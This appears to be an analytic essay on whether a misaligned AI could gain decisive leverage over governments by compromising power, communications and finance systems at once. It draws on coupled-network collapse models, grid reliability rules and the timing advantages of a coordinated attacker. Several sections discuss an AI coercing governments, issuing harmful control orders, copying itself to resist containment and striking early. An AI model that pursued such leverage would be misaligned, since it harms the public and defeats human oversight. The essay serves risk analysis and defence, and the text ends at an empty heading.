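# Could a misaligned AI gain decisive leverage by compromising many infrastructure systems at once?

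## The question and the terms it turns on

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss quickly harms a whole society, such as electric power, telecommunications, payments, water and fuel. In US law, the Patriot Act defines it as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health (quoted in Kane, Webber and colleagues, *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, a report from the research institute RAND). American policy divides these systems into sixteen sectors, which Kane and colleagues regroup into seven: communications, financial services, health care, municipal services, energy, transportation and water.

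One worry about advanced AI is that a system acting against human intentions could disable several of these sectors at once, or threaten to, and so gain leverage over governments that they could not overcome in time. This raises two narrower questions. The first is whether a single attacker that chose the target and timing of every strike would gain something that many separate attackers would not. The second is which dependencies between sectors contribute most to turning a local failure into a national one.

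Power, communications and finance are the usual examples because of how they depend on each other. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Banerjee, Das and Sen, 2017) describes how control systems in power stations and substations receive commands over communication networks, whose routers and cell towers need electricity. Theorists have built most of their models of coupled networks on this pair, and some of those models predict sudden collapse. Finance needs both power and communications, since a payment is ultimately a message between computers. It also reaches further than most sectors. *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, by Gillette, Fisher and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, classes telecommunications, banking and finance as international linkages, and a town's water supply and emergency services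 as a local one.

### A misaligned AI and a person who uses AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A criminal group that directs an AI to break into a utility is a human attacker with a powerful tool, however much of the work the AI does, because the AI is doing what its user wants.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) distinguish the two cases in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, which discusses military agents that plan and carry out cyber operations on their own. They recommend counter-proliferation, the approach states take to dangerous weapons, to stop people from acquiring such an agent. If an agent has itself gone rogue, they want research into ways of degrading it, along with sturdier infrastructure and analogue backups to limit the harm.

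The two kinds of attacker differ in other ways that affect their leverage. Governments deter people by threatening their lives, liberty, money or territory, and it is unclear what the equivalent threat to software would be. Software can also copy itself, and Dubber and Lazar argue that AI cyber agents could spread redundant copies across networks and so resist containment in ways no physical system can. But an AI runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and, if its copies are to work together, a network, whereas a human saboteur can wait out a blackout at home.

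The boundary between the cases is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) lists reasons why people might set an AI free on purpose: competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation. An AI released by a terrorist may then pursue its own aims. Sotala also describes an AI that is formally confined to advising a company but controls it in practice, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. So an AI may not need to break into important systems, because their operators may already have given it access.

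### Four ways for one system to depend on another

An interdependency is a two-way reliance between systems. *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts interdependencies into four kinds, and later work at Argonne and elsewhere still uses this scheme.

Two infrastructures are physically interdependent when each needs the other's material output, as when a railway brings coal to a power plant that supplies the railway with electricity. A cyber interdependency exists when an infrastructure's state depends on information sent over the information infrastructure, as when a railway uses computers to manage the flow of its railcars. A geographic interdependency arises when infrastructures are close together. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under a road bridge, one fire can interrupt electricity, communications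 and traffic, even though none of the three normally affects the others. Logical interdependency covers every other mechanism, and in practice it works through human decisions. For example, low petrol prices in summer lead more holidaymakers to drive, which congests the highways.

Logical dependencies are the hardest kind to study. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts have treated the category as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include it in their assessments. Physical and cyber dependencies carry faults from machine to machine, while logical ones involve the reactions of customers, traders, utility managers and ministers. The gap therefore matters for any argument about leverage, because a government's decision to give in would be one of those reactions.

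How fast a failure spreads from one system to another also depends on how tightly the two are linked. Gillette and colleagues distinguish loose links from tight ones, using a water plant as an example. A plant with a large stock of chlorine can keep running through a short interruption in deliveries, so its link to the transport system is loose. Its link to the power system is tight, because its electric pumps stop as soon as the power does. A link can also tighten over time as stocks and backup fuel run down, and Gillette and colleagues warn that a two-day outage may do more than twice the harm of a one-day outage. They add that deregulation and mergers led companies to cut spare capacity that had helped absorb disruptions.

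### Cascades, common causes and the N-1 rule

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a cause, and none of them triggers the others. An example is a storm that brings down power lines and telephone lines on the same night. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. This would happen if the storm brought down only the power lines, and the telephone masts went dead some hours later when their batteries ran out. A useful test is to ask whether the telephones would have kept working if the power had stayed on.

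Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* explains that in a cascade, each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. This is the main way in which a limited attack or accident becomes widespread. Gillette and colleagues also describe escalating failures, in which a problem in one infrastructure worsens an independent failure in another. Escalation mainly makes failures last longer and causes few new ones. For example, repairing a burst water main takes far longer when blocked roads keep crews from reaching it.

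Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure*, a glossary page from the German research organisation, calls "geographical dependency" a common but incorrect name for common-cause failure. The objection is fair, since by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's own account, the cable under the bridge does not depend on the road.

A coordinated attack is a set of attacks on several systems in which one controller chooses the targets and the timing. The failures it inflicts directly are common-cause failures, with the attacker as the cause, and the attacker has to gain access to every system that fails this way. Failures beyond those are cascades, which require no further effort from the attacker. An estimate of what a coordinated attack could do therefore depends heavily on how much of the damage one expects to come from cascades.

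Power engineers have a formal standard, the N-1 rule, for how much simultaneous loss a grid should withstand. It requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major element, where N is the full set of elements in service. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) says the elements still running after a loss must be able to cope with the new situation without breaching the grid's operating limits. Engineers call such a loss a contingency. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, defines a contingency as the unexpected failure or outage of a component such as a generator, transmission line or circuit breaker. Operators keep a list of contingencies and simulate them by computer.

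Planners have reason to consider only single losses, largely because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples, so guarding against every combination soon takes far more labour and money. Planners do sometimes consider a second loss. *Standard TPL-001-4*, an older American standard, included the case in which a second element fails after operators have adjusted to the loss of the first, but it allowed interruptions of service in that case.

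European rules define worse cases separately. An "exceptional contingency" is several contingencies occurring at once from a common cause, as would happen in a coordinated attack on a grid. An "out-of-range contingency" is several at once without a common cause, a definition that also appears in the version of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* that Britain kept after leaving the EU. A grid that passes the single-loss (N-1) test can still fail in either case, even without an attacker. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, attributed the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 to cumulative circumstances that "far exceeded" the N-1 criterion. The expert panel's final report, published by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), also found many interacting factors. The N-1 rule covers only the grid, so a grid's compliance does not guarantee that the telephone networks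 and banks it powers will keep working.

### What would count as decisive

Decisive leverage is power over others' choices great enough that governments cannot refuse, resist or recover in time. It is related to, but less demanding than, what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*, which is a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala). Such an advantage is relative, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, because a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party may have to be safe from every attack that others could mount.

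Sotala thought that threshold too high for some purposes and proposed a lower one, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. In Sotala's account, an AI might reach this level with a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, without surpassing people at everything.

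The lower bar also changes when an AI might act. An AI that is sure of winning later has good reason to wait. But Sotala argues that if a rival AI may move first, waiting lowers the odds, and an early attempt can be the best option left even if it is unlikely to succeed. An AI might also want only enough freedom of action to protect itself from more powerful systems, rather than world domination. An attack on infrastructure could therefore come from an AI that has no complete plan for what to do afterward.

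Decisive leverage concerns what governments can still choose to do, whereas Bostrom's concept is about control of the world and Sotala's is about the scale of possible harm, so it does not fall neatly between them. An AI could kill ten million people and gain no leverage if the survivors shut it down the following week. It could also, in principle, gain leverage without killing anyone, if a government believed a threat and gave in before the AI carried it out. What counts as recovering "in time" depends on how long the AI needs its leverage to last. A state that will recover in a month has lost little if the AI wants a lasting concession, but might have lost everything if the AI needs only two weeks.

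An attacker could use damage to infrastructure in three ways. It could disable the response, so that a government that wants to fight back cannot organise the effort. It could coerce another party into acting, or not acting, by threatening harm. Or it could cover some other action by keeping officials busy while that action happens elsewhere. Kane and colleagues describe an imaginary campaign by a hostile state that includes all three. Its planners want to delay a military deployment and break the public's will to fight, ultimately to hold off an American response to an invasion abroad.

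These uses have different requirements, which can conflict. Coercion requires that the victim can still receive a demand, make a decision and carry it out, and believes that the harm will stop in return. Cutting a government's communications helps to disable it but makes it harder to bargain with. Cover requires less of the victim and works best if nobody knows who is responsible, whereas a coercer has to reveal at least enough for the victim to learn what it wants.

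### The conditions for a "yes"

An attack on many systems would give a misaligned AI decisive leverage only if six conditions were all met. The following sections test these conditions against models, past failures, deliberate attacks, AI evaluations and crisis exercises.

1. Access to many systems. The AI must be able to affect several sectors, by intrusion, through people who act for it, or through a role that operators have given it. Reaching a company's office computers is not enough if the aim is to stop physical equipment, which runs on separate controllers known as operational technology.
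2. Effects at the same time. Batteries, stocks and manual procedures delay the harm by different amounts in different sectors, so simultaneous strikes need not produce simultaneous losses.
3. Spread beyond the systems hit. The wider the AI's direct access, the less it needs cascades to do the rest.
4. Damage that outlasts repair. The yardstick is how long the AI needs, which differs between a demand for a quick concession and an attempt to keep a government out of action.
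5. Conversion of damage into power. Hardship has to change what governments do, or what they are able to do, in the direction the AI wants.
6. Survival of what the AI itself needs. That includes electricity, working computers and network links, and over a longer period spare parts and the people who make and fit them.

Sotala's case for taking AI catastrophe seriously is disjunctive, meaning that many routes could lead to disaster and any one would be enough. The conditions above are conjunctive, since all six must hold. If each had an independent probability of 0.8, the probability of all six holding would be 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. But they are not independent. An AI skilled enough to enter many systems would probably also be better than most attackers at timing its effects, which makes the simple product too low. The last condition has the opposite effect, because wider and longer damage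 makes it harder for a government to recover but also makes the AI's own supply of electricity and replacement parts less certain.

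## What models of coupled networks predict

Network theory is most relevant to the third of the six conditions, the spread of damage beyond the systems hit. Its best-known result is that two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly after damage that either would survive alone. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) derives this result from a very simple model. Power engineers dispute whether it applies to real grids, and much of the dispute is about what a power station does when it loses contact with its control centre.

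### How a pair of networks collapses

A network here is a set of nodes joined by links. In a power grid, the nodes are power stations and substations, and the links are transmission lines. A node's degree is the number of links it has. When enough nodes fail, the network breaks into pieces, and theorists call the largest connected piece the giant component. Buldyrev and colleagues assume that only the giant component works, so a substation outside it counts as failed even if it is undamaged.

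Their model has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. Chance pairs each node in A with one node in B, and if either member of a pair fails, so does the other. The links inside A and B are also random, and independent of each other. The damage starts when a fraction 1 − p of A's nodes fail at random, which leaves a fraction p. Failures then pass back and forth:

1. The partners of the failed nodes fail in B, so a fraction p remains in both networks.
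2. Some of A's remaining nodes now lie outside its giant component, and they fail too. If P_A(p) is the share of remaining nodes still inside, the working fraction of A is p × P_A(p).
3. The partners of these newly failed nodes fail in B. Because the two sets of links are independent, the failures land on B's nodes at random, and B also loses whatever now lies outside its own giant component.
4. Those losses pass back to A, where they have the same effect as a larger initial removal would have had. More of A drops out, and the cycle repeats until a round brings no new failures.

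At that point two equations hold:

x = p × P_A(y)

y = p × P_B(x)

Here y is the fraction of A's nodes that would be left if one round of random removals did as much damage to A as the whole cascade, and x is the same quantity for B. In both networks, the fraction of nodes still working at the end is p × P_A(y) × P_B(x).

The equations become simpler for the standard random network, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link. Suppose A and B have the same average degree, k. Then P_A(y) and P_B(x) are equal, and a single letter, g, can stand for both. A node drops out if none of its links leads to a working node, and working out that probability gives:

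Single network: g = 1 − exp(−kpg)

Coupled pair: g = 1 − exp(−kpg²)

The square is there because the node at the far end of a link must now belong to the giant component of both networks. The square also explains the sudden collapse. In a single network, g can shrink smoothly towards zero, and some giant component survives as long as kp is greater than 1. A coupled pair cannot have a small positive g, because g² would be so much smaller than g that the right-hand side of the equation would be less than g. The smallest g at which the pair can hold together is 0.715, when kp = 2.4554. If kp is any lower, the only solution is g = 0.

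For an average degree of 4, the threshold is therefore p = 2.4554/4, or 0.614, and about 31% of nodes still work just before the collapse. A single network of the same kind lasts until p = 1/4. Solving the equations for several sizes of initial damage gives these figures:

| Nodes left after the initial removal | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
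| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

Even this pair survives the random loss of more than a third of its nodes, which is far more damage than any grid's planners prepare for. Worryingly, only a little more damage separates a system with 37% of its nodes still working from one with none.

The final collapse can develop slowly, though. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, just below the threshold. The working share fell, stayed almost level for many rounds, and then either settled or dropped to nothing, depending on small random differences between runs. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by Buldyrev, suggests that a well-timed response during the level stretch could stop the cascade with few resources.

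### Why well-connected nodes stop helping

Many real networks have a few hubs, nodes with far more links than the rest. In a single network, hubs protect against random failures, because they hold the rest of the network together and a random failure seldom hits one. In a lecture also titled *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) describe an extreme case in which the number of links per node varies so widely that a giant component survives however many nodes fail at random.

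Dependence removes this protection for two reasons. First, a hub depends on a random node in the other network, which probably has few links and is easily cut off, and the hub then fails with it. Second, a network with hubs must have more poorly connected nodes than one without hubs that has the same average degree, and those nodes drop out first. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that a pair of networks with hubs and an average degree of about 3.6 collapses when p falls to about 0.752. By the formula above, a pair of standard random networks with that average would last until p fell to about 0.686.

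### Partial dependence, distance and concentrated damage

Some real nodes, such as a server with its own emergency power supply, can manage without the other network. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) extended the model so that only a fraction of each network's nodes depend on the other. The collapse is still abrupt if that fraction is large. If it is small, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but the collapse is gradual.

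If every node in B depends on A, and the two networks have the same average degree, the collapse changes from abrupt to gradual once fewer than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B. For an average degree of 4, the threshold at 21% is p = 0.457 instead of 0.614, and about a fifth of A still works when B's giant component vanishes. Backup power therefore lets the pair survive more damage and makes its decline more gradual.

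Parshani and colleagues treat the fraction of dependent nodes as fixed, but infrastructures depend more on each other as backup supplies run down. Two networks could therefore begin a blackout with most nodes independent and exceed the critical level of dependence a day later, with no further damage. This is an inference from the model, which doesn't represent time.

Geography also changes the results, because power lines and cables mostly join places that are near each other. Theorists often represent such networks as a square lattice, a grid of points each linked to its four neighbours. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, simulated pairs of lattices with 16 million nodes each and let each dependent node rely on a partner anywhere in the other lattice. A single lattice fails gradually, breaking up once 40.7%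 of its nodes are lost, while a fully dependent pair collapses abruptly after losing 17.4%. The collapse was abrupt at every level of dependence above zero, so these lattices have no safe zone like the one Parshani and colleagues found.

That result assumes that partners can be any distance apart, whereas a telephone mast usually gets its electricity from a nearby substation. Valdez and colleagues describe a model that limits this distance. If each node depends on the node directly opposite, the two networks behave like a single lattice and fail gradually. The collapse becomes abrupt only when partners can be more than about eight lattice steps apart, and the networks are most fragile when the limit is near that distance. So the danger comes from combining local links within each network with distant dependencies between them.

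Concentrated damage can be worse than scattered damage in these models. When partners are some distance apart, a pair of lattices can be metastable, meaning it is stable until something makes a large enough hole in it. Nodes at the edge of the hole have lost some of their links, and many have also lost their partners, so the edge fails and the hole grows until nothing is left. The critical size of the hole depends on the average degree and the distance between partners, but not on the size of the whole network, so in principle damage to a tiny fraction of a very large system could destroy all of it. With more links or shorter dependencies, the lattices are stable and no hole spreads, whatever its size.

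The damage also depends on which nodes an attacker chooses. Valdez and colleagues describe a model of a single network in which each node has a limited capacity and the failure of one node shifts load to others. In a network with hubs, a single random failure seldom starts a cascade, but the loss of one node chosen for its position can greatly shrink the working network. The choice of nodes can therefore matter more than the number disabled, but only if the attacker has an accurate map of the system.

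### A test with superconductors

For more than a decade, nobody had tested this theory on a physical system in a laboratory. Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues then built one, which they described in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (2022). The experiment appeared in a journal in 2023. Their system had two layers of indium oxide, a material that loses its electrical resistance when cold enough. Each layer was a mesh of 31 by 31 thin strips. A film of aluminium oxide between the layers conducted heat but blocked electric current.

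In this experiment, a segment counts as failed when it loses superconductivity. When a small segment warms enough to regain its resistance, the current through it produces heat, which crosses the film and makes the segment opposite more likely to fail. If it does, current in that layer takes other routes, which can overload more segments, and these heat the first layer in turn.

When the team heated and cooled each layer separately, its resistance changed gradually and followed the same path in both directions. When they ran the same current of about 15 microamperes or more through both layers at once, the layers switched abruptly and together. The switch also showed hysteresis, in that superconductivity returned only after the layers had cooled below the temperature at which they had failed.

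The experiment confirms that mutual dependence can turn a gradual failure into a sudden one in a real material, without imposing the theory's rule about giant components. It also shows hysteresis, which the original model lacks, so undoing the initial cause may not be enough to restore the system. But the experiment resembles the theory more closely than it resembles any infrastructure. Every segment has a counterpart directly opposite it, the heat from a failure can only do harm, and neither layer has anything like an operator who notices a fault and reduces the load.

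*The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) simulates the same material and varies how far heat travels. As in the lattice models, the change was gradual when heat stayed local and abrupt when it travelled further. Abstract models also predict that long-range dependence makes a coupled pair more fragile, but when two coupled layers were warmed in the simulation, they stayed superconducting up to a higher temperature if heat spread across the whole system than if it stayed where it arose.

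The explanation is that a fixed amount of heat has less effect on each segment the further it spreads, whereas in the abstract models a dependency is equally strong at any distance. Local heat also falls on segments that are already carrying extra current from their failed neighbour. Yadid and colleagues describe the effect as modest and present it only as proof that such stabilisation is possible. Still, anyone applying the abstract models to infrastructure would have to check the assumption that a distant dependency is as strong as a near one.

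### What power flow changes

The engineers' main objection is that many network models misrepresent how failures spread inside a grid. In these models, a failed node passes its load to its neighbours. Electricity instead divides among all available routes, mainly according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. A connected network can also be useless if its lines cannot carry enough power to where people need it.

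*Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compares two measures of the damage caused by removing nodes from a power grid. The first is connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The second is the size of the blackout in a simulation that recalculates power flows after each failure and disconnects overloaded lines. The study used 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States, with 29,261 nodes in all, and a standard test grid of 300 nodes.

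Across all simulations in the 40 areas, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. For random failures alone, the correlation was only 0.21, or about 4% of the variation. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10% led to very large blackouts. Connectivity loss gave a rough idea of the smallest blackout to expect but little indication of the largest.

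This criticism of the method does not show that grids are safer than network theorists believe. If anything, these simulations suggest that a connectivity model can miss severe cascades in a single grid. Hines and colleagues also simplified the physics, using a linear approximation and a crude stand-in for operators' decisions, so their blackout sizes are estimates too.

Four years later, a team that again included Hines applied the same reasoning to coupled networks in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014). They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, and created a communication network by copying the grid's layout and randomly rewiring 10% of the links. They then varied the share of grid nodes connected to the communication network. For each case, they ran 1,000 simulations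 in which they removed 5% of nodes at random (about 119 at once).

With the rules of Buldyrev and colleagues, more coupling always made the system weaker. Korkali and colleagues compared this with three models that included power flow and gave the communication network a job to do. Once a minute, a control centre collected measurements from every node it could reach and worked out the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve overloaded lines. The three models differed in what happened when something failed:

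- In the "ideal" model, batteries kept all communications running through a blackout. More coupling made the system more robust.
- In the "non-ideal" model, local blackouts could disable communications. A place that lost half its electricity supply had a 50% chance of losing its communication node. More coupling still made the system more robust.
- In the "vulnerable" model, generation and demand at a node also stopped at once if its communication node failed. More coupling made the system less robust.

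The benefit of coupling came from control. Buldyrev and colleagues model the harm that one network can pass to another but not the benefit of connecting them, so more coupling can only hurt in their model. Korkali and colleagues regard their "vulnerable" case as extreme and unrealistic, because industry standards aim to stop a communication failure from shutting down power equipment.

Not all engineers agree. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) assumes that a power node fails when it loses communication. The researchers argue that this is reasonable for a grid under stress, when large imbalances can make local protection equipment disconnect generators that no controller can reach. They tested random networks of 500 nodes with an average degree of 4. When the model included only connectivity, a large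 connected piece survived until about half the nodes were lost. When they added power flow, no large connected piece survived an initial failure of any size they tried.

The simulated power lines could carry only 1.2 times their normal flow. That margin does not guarantee that a grid meets the N-1 rule, so the second result may exaggerate how fragile a well-planned grid is. In the same simulations, a simple policy of cutting demand to protect the lines failed once the initial damage exceeded 10% of the network, because it also cut power to the communications that the generators needed. A policy that protected the communication equipment's power supply kept service close to the best that an isolated grid could have achieved. In the simulations used for that comparison, the equipment drew only one ten-thousandth of the total load.

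So the two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Communications help a grid if generators can ride out a loss of contact and the communications have reliable power. They become a danger if the grid needs contact from minute to minute. Which case applies depends on the grid's equipment and settings, and may change on a bad day.

More detailed models are not always more reassuring. Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks*, distinguished generators, transmission substations and local distribution substations, and required each power node to have a working path to a control centre. In two coupled artificial networks of 1,000 nodes each, the random failure of 2.5% of nodes could black out both networks. They also used maps of a real grid and a real fibre-optic network in one American state, with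 each node depending on the nearest suitable partner. These networks were much more resistant to random failures. Local dependencies tended to keep failures local, which agrees with the lattice models.

Sturaro and colleagues left out power flow and assumed that a single working generator could supply everything connected to it, which makes their networks look too strong. They also gave communication nodes no batteries, which makes the networks look too weak. The 2.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to any real grid. The contrast between random and local dependencies is more useful, although the two sets of networks also differed in other ways.

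### When two grids share load

Coupled grids can also share load without either controlling the other. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a "sandpile" model, in which grains of sand represent load and fall on random nodes. When a node holds more than its capacity, it topples and passes a grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn.

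They applied the model to two real American grids, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them, and to idealised random networks. In the random networks, as the chance that a node had a link to the other network rose from 0.0005 to 0.075, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the other network could absorb excess load. Above 0.075, the risk rose again, because each new link gave cascades another path between the networks and also added capacity, which let more load build up before a failure.

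Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2010), in *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks*, found that sparse links between two networks make each more stable on its own but make cascades that are large in both more frequent. An owner who adds links to protect one grid may therefore raise the risk of a failure across the whole region. A government has much less outside help to draw on after a regional blackout than after a local one, when it can turn to an unaffected neighbour.

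Korkali and colleagues instead found that the best amount of coupling in their models was either none or as much as possible, rather than an intermediate amount. The two results are compatible because links that carry load and links that carry instructions do different things. Together, the results rule out any general claim that more connection between infrastructures is good or bad.

### The sizes of real blackouts

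Historical records offer a partial check on these models. Valdez and colleagues report that blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, both in the records and in some simulations that include power flow. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time that size doubles. Large blackouts are rare, but much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do.

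The sandpile model produces the same kind of pattern. In its simplest mathematical treatment, the frequency of cascades is proportional to their size raised to the power −3/2, so cascades ten times as large are about 32 times as rare. This exponent comes from the model, not from measurements of real blackouts.

Some researchers have proposed that grids evolve on their own towards a critical state in which cascades of every size are possible. Preventing small failures may also make large ones more likely. Brummitt and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which leaves more fuel for a big one. If so, a grid's long record of reliable service may be a poor guide to how it would respond to an unusual shock.

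Other models of overload give a different pattern, with many small blackouts, some nearly total ones and few in between. Valdez and colleagues trace the difference to how the simulations disconnect overloaded lines. Disconnecting one line at a time and recalculating the flows after each produces the power law, while disconnecting all overloaded lines together produces the split pattern. The order and speed of failures can therefore change the result even when the grid and the initial damage are the same.

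The blackout record is evidence that a small initial fault sometimes becomes a very large blackout. It is weaker evidence about a coordinated attack, because storms, equipment faults and human error caused most of the blackouts in it. We also can't tell from blackout sizes alone how long the power stayed off or whether other sectors failed too.

### What carries over to real systems

Buldyrev and colleagues do not claim that their model describes an actual grid. They used power and communications as their example, and later versions of the work added a map of Italy's 2003 blackout. In the 2020 review, Valdez and colleagues say the model "cannot be directly applied" to a grid and its control system, and that the example was only an illustration. A part of a grid does not fail merely because it has separated from the largest piece, and engineers sometimes split a grid into independent islands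 on purpose to stop a cascade. The review defends simple models as a way to discover which kinds of behaviour are possible and what causes them.

Taken literally, the model fits real grids badly. Nodes in the Polish grid that Korkali and colleagues used have about 2.42 links on average. A fully dependent pair of standard random networks needs an average of at least 2.4554 to hold together at all, so the model predicts that a pair with as few links as that grid would collapse before anyone damaged it. Yet grids with that few links run every day. The mismatch arises partly because a random network with this average leaves about 9% of its nodes with no links, whereas planners connect every substation. The more important reason is that real dependencies are partial, mostly local, and backed by batteries or manual control.

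The rule that only the giant component works also partly causes the sudden collapse. Valdez and colleagues describe a variant in which smaller pieces keep working if they have at least a certain number of nodes. When that minimum is small, the collapse becomes gradual, even though the two networks still depend on each other. A real-world equivalent is a region that can run on its own generators and communications when cut off from the rest of the grid.

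Across quite different models, the most dangerous dependencies are those that take effect at once, have no backup and reach far beyond the area of the original damage. For power and communications, the main concerns are therefore generators that cannot run safely without remote control and communication equipment that loses power when the local supply fails. An attacker who counted on cascades would need many such dependencies to exist, and a defender can remove some of them with batteries and local controls.

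None of these models can give the probability that an attack on several sectors would bring down a country. Most cover two networks, usually power and communications, and leave out water, fuel and payments. Valdez and colleagues describe models with many networks, in which even short-range dependencies cause an abrupt collapse once there are more than eleven lattices. But these models assume that each node depends completely on its partners. The basic models measure a cascade in rounds, and a round could stand for a second or a day. Most leave out repair, so they cannot show whether a system would recover within the time an attacker needed.

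These models also treat a node as either working or failed. Korkali and colleagues found that communications protect a grid because the control centre sends helpful instructions. In their simulations, the centre can lose contact but never gives a harmful order. An AI that had taken over part of a control system, or that operators had put in charge of one, could give such orders. The connections that made the grid more robust in the simulations would then carry the AI's instructions too, and the harm this could do would depend on safeguards that these models do not include.

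## One coordinated attacker compared with many separate ones

In the network models, all the initial damage happens at once. A single attacker could arrange this, but separate attackers would rarely do so by chance. We can find out what coordination adds by holding the number of successful attacks fixed and changing only their timing.

### Thirty outages in a year

Suppose that attackers who know nothing of each other cause an average of 30 outages a year in one country. Each outage lasts two days, and the times are random and independent. That makes 60 outage-days a year, so the average number under way at any moment is 60/365, or about 0.16. The number under way follows a Poisson distribution: if the average is m, the chance of exactly n at once is e^(−m) × mⁿ/n!. This gives the following figures:

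| Outages under way at once | Share of the time | Time in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 310 days |
| One | 13.9% | 51 days |
| Two | 1.1% | 4 days |
| Three or more | 0.07% | 6 hours |

Suppose separate attackers cause 30 outages a year at random times, each lasting two days. Three outages would coincide about once every three years, typically for less than a day. A single attacker could launch the same 30 attacks at once, so that all 30 outages overlapped for two days. Independent attackers would have to cause about 5,475 outages a year to keep an average of 30 under way.

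The controller's advantage shrinks as outages become more frequent or longer. With 60 random outages a year, three or more overlap 0.46% of the time, seven times as often as with 30. With 30 outages that each last 20 days, three or more overlap 23% of the time. Coordination therefore adds most when defenders repair things quickly. If AI merely made attacks cheaper for many unconnected criminals, overlap would also grow faster than the number of attacks.

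### When overlap makes things worse

If the harm from each outage doesn't depend on the others, timing makes no difference to the total. Thirty towns that each lose their water for two days suffer 60 outage-days whether the outages happen in one week or over a year, provided that each town has its own repair crew and emergency supplies. Overlap can also reduce the total. For example, a shop already closed by a power cut loses nothing more when card payments fail.

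So a controller gains from overlap only where a defence works against a few simultaneous failures but not against many. The collapse threshold in the network models is one example, and the N-1 rule is a more practical one. Suppose all 30 outages were losses of major elements in one grid, and operators needed, say, half an hour after each loss to make the grid secure again. A second random loss would occur within half an hour of the first about once in 20 years. A controller could cause two losses together at the first attempt, although a grid may well survive a particular pair.

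Limited repair capacity creates another threshold. Suppose the country has two repair crews, each of which needs two days to end an outage. If 30 outages occur at random times over a year, both crews are already busy when a new one begins only about 1% of the time, and the yearly total stays close to 60 outage-days. If all 30 begin at once, the crews restore two systems every two days and finish on day 30. The total is then 480 outage-days, eight times as many from the same number of attacks, and the average outage lasts 16 days instead of two. This added delay bears directly on whether a government could recover in time.

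A small stock of spare parts is enough if suppliers can refill it between failures, but simultaneous failures can empty it. Mutual aid, in which utilities lend each other crews and equipment, depends on some of them having crews to lend, so it works much better for a storm that hits one region than for an attack that hits every region.

The power industry has established procedures for hurricanes and ice storms but much less experience with rare, very damaging events, according to a summary on the website OurEnergyPolicy. *Framework for Modeling High-Impact, Low-Frequency Power Grid Events* (Veeramany, Unwin and colleagues, 2015) points out that planning reserves for the simultaneous loss of several grid assets requires some idea of how likely and how severe such a loss would be. A utility can't easily justify paying for crews it might never need.

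Governments have shared reserves too. Kane and colleagues expect attacks on infrastructure to strain national defence resources quickly and force policymakers to choose between urgent tasks. In their hypothetical campaign, the president calls National Guard units into federal service while state governors want the same units for emergency work in their states. The federal and state governments may each have planned to use those units.

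The two-crew example probably overstates the damage. Crews would start with the outages that matter most, and people would improvise repairs they would never accept in normal times. The last few outages to be repaired might then do little harm per day.

### Simultaneity without a coordinator

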